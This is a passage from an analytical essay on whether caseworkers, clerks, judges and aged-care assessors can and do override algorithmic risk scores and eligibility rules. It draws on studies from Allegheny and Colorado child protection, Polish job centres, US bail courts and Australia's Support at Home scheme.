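When a score surprised them, teams usually looked for faults in the tool and kept their decision. One caseworker who was surprised by a score said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Teams argued that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. They screened out one referral with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, they thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent the child did not stay with overnight, when the current concern was about a step-parent.

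Some of these arguments were sound. The model used nothing from the current report, so it could not account for a new injury or a recent divorce. Other arguments rested on guesses about the model. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only past record was a drunk-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. The caseworkers had received three hours of training, which did not cover the technical details. Some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used.

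The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision, and in both the team became more cautious about screening out an allegation. In the first, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker went back to the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching, and urged the others to reconsider. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a caseworker no longer felt comfortable with the decision. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two investigations.

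The researchers got a similar result when they used a logistic regression to relate the teams' decisions to the scores. They found no significant association, with a coefficient of −0.02 per point on the scale and a standard error of 0.04. The estimate is fairly imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, and at the upper end a child with a score of 20 would have about three times the odds of an investigation as a child with a score of 1. The test suggests that scores did not come close to determining decisions, but it cannot show whether a score changed anyone's mind, which is why the transcripts are so useful.

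Teams consulted the score when they were supposed to and didn't treat it as a threat to their professional authority, so they weren't resisting it on principle. The researchers suggest that the teams' familiar, consensus-based procedure may have discouraged them from deferring to the score. They also note that the tool was new, and that caseworkers tend not to stay long in the job and have a weak position in the organisation, which may have made open resistance less likely. The caseworkers knew they were being recorded, which may have affected their behaviour. The county has since changed both the tool and its meetings, so teams there may now behave differently.

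### Poland's clerks rarely changed a result

Polish job centres used an automated profiling system from 2014 to 2019. It followed fixed rules, although outsiders sometimes mistook it for artificial intelligence. The software answered eight of the 24 questions in a questionnaire from existing records, and a clerk filled in the other sixteen while interviewing the unemployed person (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025, *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*). Each answer or combination of answers earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points separately for how far the person was from employment and how ready they were to take up work. It then multiplied the two totals by set coefficients and compared the outcome with fixed boundaries to recommend one of three profiles.

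The profile determined what help a person could get. People in profile II could apply for a wide range of training and subsidised work, if funding was available. People in profile III could not join any of the regular programmes and had almost no alternatives in practice. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), a third of unemployed people were in that group.

Clerks had the final say and changed fewer than 4 percent of profiles. Yet in an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 percent of job-centre staff said the system was useless in their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, likewise found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. They attribute the reluctance partly to policy and to how the job centres were organised,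 and their analysis covers electronic surveillance, management and working conditions. Clerks had to explain their choice only if they changed the recommended profile.

The low correction rate also understates the clerks' disagreement, because they sometimes chose answers that would lead to the profile they wanted. They could do this because the questionnaire left a good deal to their judgement. For example, they had to record one main reason for registering, even if the person had several. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an earlier paper on the Polish system, found that clerks had to make many such judgements without legal rules to guide them.

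Suppose a clerk disagrees with the expected profile in 15 of 100 cases. The clerk chooses other answers to get a different profile in eight of them, openly overrides three and accepts the remaining four. The official correction rate would be 3 percent, although the clerk disagreed with 15 percent of the results. Choosing other answers may get a client the right help, but it leaves no record that the rule produced a bad result. It also makes the client's help depend on whether the clerk is willing to do it. GISWatch reports that some clerks adjusted profiles to meet clients' expectations, while for many others the computer effectively made the decision.

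Clerks could not have discovered the system's most serious fault from their own cases. The law said that help should fit a person's needs, but the ministry set the scoring to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the other two. It later changed the targets to 70 percent in profile II and 15 percent in each of the others. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur report that the ministry had done no statistical analysis of whether the profiles matched people's needs. A clerk might see that one man needed training he could not get, without knowing that the boundary that excluded him came from a planned division of the budget.

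The government withdrew the scheme in 2019 because of a legal challenge. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had gone to court to obtain the scoring rules and campaigned against profiling. The country's Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified the types of personal data in the statute instead of leaving them to a ministerial regulation. The tribunal did not settle whether the profiles had been right.

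### Automation bias or working conditions?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's result too much, so that people stop checking it or dismiss evidence that it is wrong. This could explain why Polish clerks accepted so many profiles. Alternatively, the clerks may have recognised bad profiles but lacked the time, authority or protection from blame to do anything about them. Training people to be more sceptical could reduce automation bias, but it would not help a clerk who already thinks a profile is wrong and expects trouble for changing it.

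The evidence suggests that working conditions, more than automation bias, lead workers to follow results they doubt. Polish clerks criticised the algorithm and still accepted its profiles, and workers in Allegheny followed scores against their own judgement. Automation bias cannot easily explain this behaviour, but the burden of overriding a result helps explain it. Workers in Allegheny had to write an explanation for their biggest departures from the score and knew that a team was counting them. In Douglas County, where the researchers saw no sign that teams expected routine pushback from supervisors, high scores rarely changed a decision. Fear of blame still mattered there, and one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to screen out a referral "because of the score".

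But this does not rule out automation bias. Supervisors and some screeners in Allegheny used the score when they were unsure, and one screener relied on it more when in a hurry. Lack of time can lead people to trust a score without checking it, so both explanations can apply to the same decision. In Douglas County, teams accepted scores that agreed with them without question, which may also have been a form of excessive trust. An agency that counts only overrides would miss it, because the worker and the score agree.

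Lack of training does not by itself predict whether workers will follow a score. Workers in both American counties knew little about their tools, which led some in Allegheny to follow the score and most teams in Douglas to find reasons to discount it. In both counties, this limited knowledge made it hard for workers to tell a faulty score from one they merely disliked.

Workers may also want to use a result for reasons largely unrelated to its accuracy. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers and interviewed five who specialised in job placement. The caseworkers struggled to understand an algorithm that predicted long-term unemployment, but they thought AI could be valuable if it helped them argue to managers that a client needed extra resources. A caseworker might therefore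 cite a high risk score to get help for someone while doubting the prediction. The workshop was about possible uses, so it does not show how often this happens.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025, *Journal of European Social Policy*) is the most direct attempt to test explanations based on working conditions. It argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected their work setting. Using interviews and other evidence, it identifies four groups of factors that shape how workers oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The argument is persuasive, but the study concerns the same Polish profiling system, so it does not show that the explanation holds in another country.

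To separate the explanations more clearly, researchers could give workers the same cases, include some deliberately wrong scores, and require only half of the workers to justify an override. If both groups accepted the wrong scores equally often, the need to justify overrides would probably not be the cause. None of the studies described here ran such an experiment.

### The case against relying on human oversight

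Governments often defend these tools by saying that a person makes the final decision. Poland's ministry, for example, designed profiling to produce recommendations that clerks could reject. Green (2022) argues that requiring this kind of human oversight is a poor safeguard. People often cannot do the checking these policies expect, so the promise of oversight can make a flawed tool seem legitimate without fixing it. That promise also allows agencies and software vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm the tool causes.

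Green proposes to put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after the public or its representatives had reviewed and approved that justification.

Poland's experience supports much of this argument. Clerks had the formal power to correct profiles, but they seldom used it openly, and they could not see that the ministry had set the boundaries so that each profile would contain a planned share of people. Douglas County also supports it, though less obviously. Its teams were willing to disagree with scores, but some of their reasons were false, and a worker who often overrides a tool is not necessarily good at finding its mistakes.

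But some workers do catch errors that nobody else is in a position to see. One was the Allegheny screener who knew that a child's father was in jail. If the county had automatically investigated families with high scores, that family could have been investigated because of a man who had no contact with the child. Kawakami and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of the county's decisions, which found that workers could reliably detect and override erroneous scores.

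One reply to Green is to keep human oversight but test whether it works. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, a paper on the European Union's data protection and AI laws, argues for continuous and rigorous assessment of the people who are supposed to control these systems. It warns that without this assessment, oversight may fail to protect the people affected by the decisions and could even make things worse for them. Green also wants evidence that oversight works. The main difference is that Green wants it before an agency adopts the tool, along with a democratic decision about whether to adopt it.

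Evidence collected later is useful only if someone acts on it. The Polish ministry produced a report on the reasons for changing profiles in 2014, the year the system began, and published further evaluations in 2016. The ministry could have used the clerks' objections to question the scoring rules, but profiling continued until 2019.

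## Do clients fare better when workers can depart from the score?

When workers can override a score, they will correct some mistakes and introduce others. The cleanest test of whether overrides help clients overall would assign some cases to workers who may depart from the score and others to workers who must follow it, then compare how the clients fared. Nobody has run that experiment in child protection. Researchers have instead studied a software fault that gave workers wrong scores, compared workers' decisions with those an algorithm would have made, and run trials in which only some teams saw a score. In these studies, all the scores came from trained models, and workers or their supervisors always made the final decision.

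### A fault that showed workers wrong scores

Until late 2017, a fault in Allegheny County's screening tool fed the model some incorrect data. Some database queries returned zero when the records held another value, so a family with a long history could appear to have little or none. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, since deliberately showing workers wrong scores would have been unethical. They recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the one workers saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

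Workers often investigated families whose scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, but about 30 percent of the rest. If they had followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. After investigating, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

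Workers were less successful with families whose scores were too high. They screened in these families about as often as families with correct scores, except at the top of the scale. They screened in 66 percent of all reports marked as mandatory screen-ins and 57 percent of those marked by mistake, so most of the wrongly marked families faced an investigation.

These figures aren't proof that workers knew when a score was wrong, because higher-risk families would still look higher-risk to a worker who ignored the score and relied on the call and the family's records. But workers did use the score. After the tool arrived, they screened in 71 percent of the reports that qualified as mandatory screen-ins, up from 58 percent of equivalent reports before, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 percent. Most likely, they gave the score some weight but also used what else they knew.

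De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why this worked. Workers could still open the county's records, which showed the correct history even when the model had received a zero. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. Workers hired later might do worse, but the study could not test this.

In a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova used regression to compare reports with similar correct scores and allegations, adjusting for which worker handled them. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was correct. But the fault did not affect families at random. Families whose scores were too low were also more likely to receive services after an investigation, so they may have been at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated.

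The longer paper also reports signs that mistaken "mandatory" marks led to unnecessary investigations, although there were only 41 such cases. Both papers evaluate workers' decisions largely by whether the agency then offered services or reopened a case. Those are also agency decisions, and they don't show whether the child was better off.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if the Allegheny tool had made the decisions itself. The county never proposed this, so the researchers had to assume a rule under which the tool would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more. They chose 15 because the tool labelled those scores "high risk" and the rule would have produced roughly as many investigations as the workers did. They used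 corrected scores for the period of the fault.

Under this rule, the county would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool actually screened in 61.8 percent and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points. The algorithm's gap depends on the cut-off, and a cut-off of 15 produced one of the largest. But the workers' gap was smaller than the algorithm's at every cut-off the researchers tried from 10 upwards.

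Workers screened out 22 percent of all Black children against the algorithm's rule, but they also screened in about 13 percent whom the rule would have screened out. They therefore didn't achieve this simply by screening out more Black families.

The racial gap was smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced mostly because of workers' own judgement, and it was not much larger before they had the tool. Cheng and colleagues put it at 11.3 points in the year and a half before the tool was introduced. Fogliato and colleagues, who selected and grouped the reports differently, found a gap of 9 points both before and after, compared with 15 points for the algorithm alone. However, *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) found that the same tool reduced racial gaps in screening, case openings and removals,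 according to a summary in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026). Vaithianathan, who co-wrote both papers, led the team that developed the tool.

A smaller gap in investigation rates isn't necessarily better for children. If more children in one group are in danger, investigating both groups at the same rate could leave some of them unprotected. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and also found that the algorithm predicted the outcomes it was trained to predict better than workers did. But many workers were more concerned with a child's present safety, so a decision that looks wrong when judged by those outcomes may have been right for the child.

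Evaluations done for the county found mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues, the first found that the tool improved the accuracy of decisions to screen children in but may have slightly reduced the accuracy of decisions to screen them out. It also found that the racial gap narrowed in investigations but may have widened in accuracy. A later evaluation of an updated version of the tool, for Allegheny County (2023), found a lower risk of further child-protection episodes in the 180 days after a report. The county had changed its policies and practices at the same time, so the evaluators could not separate the effects of those changes from the tool's.

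### What happened when researchers randomised access to a score

Randomised trials can separate a tool's effect from other changes. The most detailed one, described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five workers decided whether to investigate each report. They could look up a score much like Douglas County's for a random half of households. The other households' scores stayed hidden, even if someone reported the family again. Teams could ignore the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available.

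The researchers measured the children's health using hospital records from across the state. These records were a better test than later reports or removals, because the agency itself decides on removals, and reports depend on who notices a family. The researchers compared all the children whose scores were available to the team, whether or not the team looked at the scores, with all those whose scores were hidden.

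Children in the first group had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. The evidence for this reduction is only suggestive (p = 0.068). If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100. Earlier versions of the paper reported a 29 percent reduction.

The researchers also combined injuries and five other kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available (p = 0.046). The reduction was greatest among the children with the most worrying records. About 6 in 1,000 children whose teams had access to the score fell into the worst 1 percent of the whole sample, compared with 15 in 1,000 of the others. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison or specified in advance how they would combine the six measures.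 Most other ways of combining them gave similar results, but a simple count of separate visits gave weaker evidence (p = 0.10). The trial found no significant effect on later reports or removals.

Teams seem to have been better at choosing which children to investigate when they could see the score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. Children whom teams with access chose not to investigate also had less harm afterwards, although this result was weaker. These benefits didn't come from following the scores more closely, since teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. They investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool.

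The meeting notes give a clue to how this happened. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to mention custody, other children in the home, and what was new compared with the past. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some effort piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how it related to the current allegation. The benefits were almost entirely in complex cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in the notes. This fits Grimon and Mills's explanation, but the notes vary a lot in detail and cannot prove it.

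The evidence on inequality is weaker. Differences in harm appeared to shrink by more than half in all four comparisons (Black and other children, Hispanic and non-Hispanic children, girls and boys, and poorer and better-off children), but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version reported a highly significant result for the four comparisons together, but the researchers have since traced that result to a mistake in how they used their statistical software.

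The change was clearer in investigations of Black children with below-median scores. Teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate these children than other children with similarly low scores, but the difference almost disappeared when teams had the tool. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. When the researchers added hospital records to identify children's race, the change was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

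*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny saw either the usual case records alone or the records plus a risk score. The score led to more foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for those at lower risk. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

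In Northampton, the score led to more intervention for high-scoring children, which did not happen in Colorado. The fall in later reports is encouraging but harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. Children in foster care no longer live in the home that people were reporting, so placements alone could account for some of the fall. A placement may also protect a child but be a serious loss for the parent, and the two may disagree about whether the score helped.

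Grimon and Mills describe a trial in Douglas County, where Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) found only slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates. The trial had too little statistical power to show how the children fared afterwards. The pandemic disrupted it, and researchers assigned access to the score by team and day instead of by family. A family reported again could therefore switch groups, which made long-term effects harder to detect.

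Haim and Vaithianathan also found modest effects in a large county in the western United States. Because of a technical limitation, screening teams there could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. The researchers used about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was introduced. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more of the remaining cases to a less intrusive type of assessment. Decisions about higher-risk reports didn't change, and the effects faded over time.

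### How to estimate what an algorithm would have done alone

No algorithm made the decisions in any of these trials. Letting one do so in Colorado would have conflicted with the law, which requires investigating some allegations regardless of the family's history and rules out investigating others that don't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if an algorithm had decided, using data on the children whose scores were hidden from the teams.

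They first ranked these children by score and supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30 percent, to match the proportion that teams investigated. This is enough to calculate how many children from each group the algorithm would investigate, which is also how Cheng and colleagues estimated racial gaps. It isn't enough to calculate how the children would fare, because nobody knows what would have happened to a child after a different decision. The researchers filled that gap with assumptions:

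| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the child's actual outcome | Use the actual outcome, assuming the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| **Team did not investigate** | Reduce the child's actual harm by an assumed benefit of investigation | Use the child's actual outcome |

For a child whom only the algorithm would have investigated, the estimated harm is:

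max(yᵢ − R, H)

Here yᵢ is the child's actual score on the harm index, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the lowest possible score, which a child with no relevant hospital visits would have. If a child's harm score was 0.8 and an investigation would have reduced it by 0.5, the estimate is 0.3. A child already at the minimum could not have benefited, however large R is.

Nobody knows the true value of R, so the researchers tried a range of values. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favor, that cancelling an investigation never left a child worse off. For benefits below one standard deviation, which they considered realistic, teams with access to the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. For comparison, children who went into foster care had harm scores about half a standard deviation higher than those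 who did not.

The estimate has other limitations. It assumes that an investigation benefits every child equally, apart from those who reach the minimum. This may understate the algorithm's benefit if the children it would pick have more to gain than average. The assumption about cancelled investigations is generous only if investigations don't themselves cause harm, and Grimon and Mills note that they can be intrusive and traumatic. The result also applies only to this algorithm, which had no information about the current allegation. The researchers calculated that a hypothetical rule with perfect predictions of future harm could outperform the teams if investigations had large enough benefits.

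A second calculation examined whether teams should have investigated more of the highest-scoring children. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate later had harm scores almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A rule requiring an investigation might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so such a rule could have prevented less harm. The reduction is large, but the evidence for it is fairly weak (p = 0.070).

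### Evidence that overrides can make decisions worse

Studies of American courts give more reason to worry about discretion. Judges setting bail decide whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. Some judges see a prediction of whether the person will miss court or commit another crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90 percent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm.

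Overrides can also be unfair. Cheng and colleagues describe a study by Alex Albright in which judges' bail decisions became more racially unequal after an algorithm was introduced, and were more unequal than the algorithm's recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that judges were more likely to override a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, which widened the gap across the state.

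A risk score may still influence a judge who is free to disregard it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges using risk scores in sentencing gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. The right to override a score therefore may not fully protect a defendant whose score is too high.

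These findings don't transfer directly to child protection. A bail algorithm predicts something close to what the judge has to consider, so an override that makes the prediction worse is often a mistake. A child-protection worker has to decide whether the current allegation justifies an investigation, which the score doesn't measure. Workers in Allegheny and Colorado also had useful information that the model lacked, and the Colorado teams made decisions together. Each difference could help explain why discretion looks better in child protection, but no study has varied them one at a time.

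The court studies still make it hard to argue that workers should have a general right to override scores because they know best. Even in Allegheny, workers corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high. That gives some protection to children whose risk the model underestimates, but less to families facing an unnecessary investigation.

### What the trials did not test

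The trials in Colorado, Northampton and Douglas tested whether giving workers a score helps. The Colorado teams had full authority to decide in both groups, so the trial can't isolate how much that authority contributed to the fall in injuries. The estimates of what an algorithm would have done alone address that question more directly, but they depend on assumptions about decisions that nobody made.

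None of these studies tested a procedure for contesting a result on a client's behalf. A trial could give some families their score, the facts behind it, and an advocate who could ask for a correction or a second decision. Researchers could then measure how many mistakes were found, how long corrections took, and whether the new decisions were better. The studies of the fault in Allegheny's scoring tool come closest because they involve scores that were wrong, but the workers were making their usual decisions and no family was challenging a score.

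In the Colorado trial, only the screening teams could look up the scores, and families had no say in how the teams used them. Hospital records could not show whether a parent thought the decision was fair or had evidence that the agency's records were wrong. If a team decided not to investigate and offered no other help, the family often never learned that anyone had reported them.

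## What happens when workers may not change the result?

Every team in the child-protection trials could ignore the score. But when workers assess older Australians for help at home, an algorithm calculates each person's level of care, and the assessor may not replace it, even with good clinical reasons for thinking it wrong. This has been the rule since 1 November 2025, when the government launched Support at Home, its scheme for funding home care.

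The algorithm is part of the *Integrated Assessment Tool* (IAT), a digital questionnaire that assessors complete with the client. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, expected about half a million assessments this year, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). The aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reports that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists the algorithm is a set of legal rules, not artificial intelligence. The department's description is mostly accurate, but one part of the calculation looks more like a statistical model.

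### One assessment from interview to review

Suppose an 83-year-old widow asks for help because she struggles to wash and sometimes forgets her tablets. An assessor interviews her and enters the answers online, in an app or on a paper form. Non-clinical assessors can complete home-support assessments and clinical assessors can complete comprehensive ones, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026). Weisenberger (2026) reports in *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable* that about one in four people never meet their assessor because the interview is by phone. An assessor on the phone has to rely on the widow's own account of how she gets in and out of the bath.

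The questionnaire includes 11 validated instruments, which are standard tests that researchers have checked for reliability. One measures mobility, and others screen for depression or memory loss. The assessor uses only those that apply. The widow forgot her tablets, so the assessor should test her memory.

The algorithm then works out her level of care in three layers, according to internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom-of-information law. The first layer identifies what she can do for herself, and the second assesses how well her current help meets her needs. The third looks for "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and help. She may get no ongoing support, a place in a separate home-support programme, or one of eight Support at Home levels.

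In an October 2025 email, an official explained that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations. Like the Douglas County formula, such equations give each factor a weight, normally fitted to past cases. The weights are the same for every client, so the whole calculation is a fixed rule. But an advocate who had only the Rules could not redo the calculation for the widow.

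A separate algorithm gives the widow a priority category, which affects how soon her funding arrives. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to decide, then approves the services and the level, and the widow receives notice of the decision.

If the assessor made a mistake in the answers, a delegate has 42 days from the decision to request a correction. If the widow disagrees with her level, she or her registered supporter has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department in writing for a review. The department's questions and answers for assessment organisations include a question about what happens if the client, the assessor or the delegate disagrees with the result, but the answer mentions only the client's right to a review. An assessor who thinks the level is wrong therefore has no way of their own to challenge it.

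A review may not help much either. The department holds that the Rules allow only the ongoing level the algorithm produces. A reviewer who applies the same Rules can change the level if an answer was wrong, but it is harder to see what the reviewer could do if every answer was right and the level was still too low for the widow to live safely at home.

### How assessors lost the override

Assessors had expected more say. HelloCare reports that guidance from May 2025 let them accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had buttons for doing so. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. If so, the department was still telling assessors they could adjust results about a year later.

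The new instruction came just before the launch. Officials prepared an updated manual and talking points for calls to every assessment organisation. Assessors could still override a result to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They could not use the override to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The talking points also ruled out overrides for First Nations clients, although assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests.

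So an assessor who thought level 3 was too little for the widow could depart from the result to recommend a nursing home, but not to recommend level 4.

The override button stayed in the software, and anyone who used it had to enter a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise unauthorised ones with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to begin with a "supportive and educational approach". Allegheny's call screeners worried about how often they overrode their tool, even though they were allowed to. An Australian assessor who overrides a home-support level is disobeying an instruction, and the assessor's employer depends on the department for its contract.

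The department said it had clear legal guidance for the change. Under the Aged Care Act, a delegate must set levels according to the Rules, which define the criteria for each level. A worker in Allegheny can weigh a family's risk score against other evidence, but in Australia the department reads the law as permitting only the level the algorithm produces. An assessor can therefore be right that the widow needs more help and still have no legal ground for giving it to her.

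Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant who now receives home care herself, sat on the group that designed the tool. She too objected to the finished system, calling it a betrayal of the group's intentions, according to HelloCare (2026). The group had wanted a tool that took account of assessors' notes and adjustments.

### What the department had tested

The department's talking points included an answer for assessors who asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the level right. The answer was that the algorithm used data from more than 22,000 assessments. Those assessments came from a three-month trial, begun in April 2023 mainly to collect data for refining the classification system. A large data set cannot show that the finished algorithm gives people the right level, although it can help build a good one.

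The department hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to review whether the trial data were complete, reliable and free of bias. The firm did not review the modelling. It noted that assessors had used the depression scale and two incontinence scales in under 3 percent of the 22,002 assessments each. This was probably because few clients met the criteria for them. Assessors also seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. For some conditions, the trial therefore had data from far fewer than 22,002 assessments.

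Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside funding assessments without determining the funding. It thought such systems should run for a period without directly affecting funding before full use. An important consideration in its review was that a person might still make the final funding decision. It did not assess whether the system would perform well enough to do without that person, which was "out of scope". The government then removed the assessor's final say, which the firm had not endorsed.

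Officials later confirmed to a Senate committee that the algorithm was never trialled before its launch, according to Aged Care Guide. The department has since also pointed to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. These might show how the algorithm spreads people across the levels. To find out whether the levels are right, the department would need a separate judgement of each person's needs. For example, experienced clinicians could assess a sample of clients without seeing the algorithm's results.

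Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that such a test matters because each of the 11 instruments has an error rate and the errors compound. If each instrument had a 5 percent chance of a wrong reading, and the errors were independent, an assessment with three instruments would contain at least one wrong reading 14 percent of the time:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

With all 11, the figure would be 43 percent. But assessors rarely need all 11, a wrong reading may not change the level, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The argument is a good reason to test the algorithm, but it doesn't show that most of the results are wrong. The article also suggests that the algorithm may give people systematically less than experts would. This concern is more serious because errors in one direction do not cancel out.

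### The government's case for standard results

The department says that funding for aged care is limited and that standard results distribute it consistently and equitably. This aim is reasonable, because it is unfair for two people with the same needs to get different levels of support when one has a more generous assessor. On a fixed budget, the extra support also leaves less for everyone else. The studies of bail judges also show that overrides can make decisions less accurate and less equal, which might well make a government hesitate to let thousands of assessors adjust results.

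But consistent results can still be wrong, as they would be if an algorithm placed everyone one level too low. The algorithm also guarantees the same level only when the answers are the same, and assessors may record different answers for similar clients. One assessor may record that the widow washes without help, while another may notice that she avoids the bath because she is afraid of falling.

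An assessor who cannot change the result may also be tempted to change the answers, as Polish job-centre clerks did. The department's monitoring of overrides would not detect this.

The budget argument is also hard to reconcile with the department's statement to assessors that the algorithm allocates funding by clinical need. If level 3 is what the widow needs, the department should be able to show that with clinical evidence. But if level 3 is what the country can afford, clinical evidence that she needs more will not refute it, and her advocate would do better to appeal to politicians.

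Rae has claimed that the new system is fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. He said the median wait for an assessment was under a month, compared with waits of up to ten months before, but this compares a typical wait with an extreme one. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, by Australia's national auditor, the ANAO, reports an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the launch, with about 113,150 people in the queue. Waits may well have fallen since, but the length of the queue for interviews has little bearing on whether assessors should be able to correct the result afterwards.

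The minister also said there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. That person collects the information but cannot override the algorithm's result. At a Senate hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of having assessors was if they could not override the algorithm and it did not use their qualitative input.

### Complaints from clients and assessors

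HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that families, assessors and advocacy groups had made hundreds of complaints by April 2026. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of people getting an incorrect result, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged-care advisory panel, compared the system to robo-debt.

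Some of the strongest objections concern motor neurone disease, which gradually takes away a person's ability to move, speak and breathe. In MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), the charity's chief executive, Clare Sullivan, said the system was "not just flawed" but harmful for people with the disease. In a speech about assessors' inability to override the algorithm, the opposition senator Paul Scarr raised the case of someone with the disease who had sought more support (*Senate Speech*). The tool may serve such people badly, plausibly because the first two layers describe what a person can do and how much help they have now, while someone with motor neurone disease may need much more within months. A clinician would plan for that decline, but the algorithm can account for it only if the compounding factors include it.

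None of this shows how often the algorithm is wrong. It could be very accurate, since 150 examples are few among hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, but it could also be poor, with many errors unreported because many older people won't know that their level is wrong or have the energy to complain.

Requests for review rose nearly six-fold in a year, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. The increase suggests much more dissatisfaction, but the scheme, its fees and the law all changed at the same time. The proportion of reviews, and of any later tribunal cases, that led to a different level would be more informative. Even that could mislead, because if reviewers must apply the same Rules, they may reject a request from someone whose level is too low.

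### What the Ombudsman found

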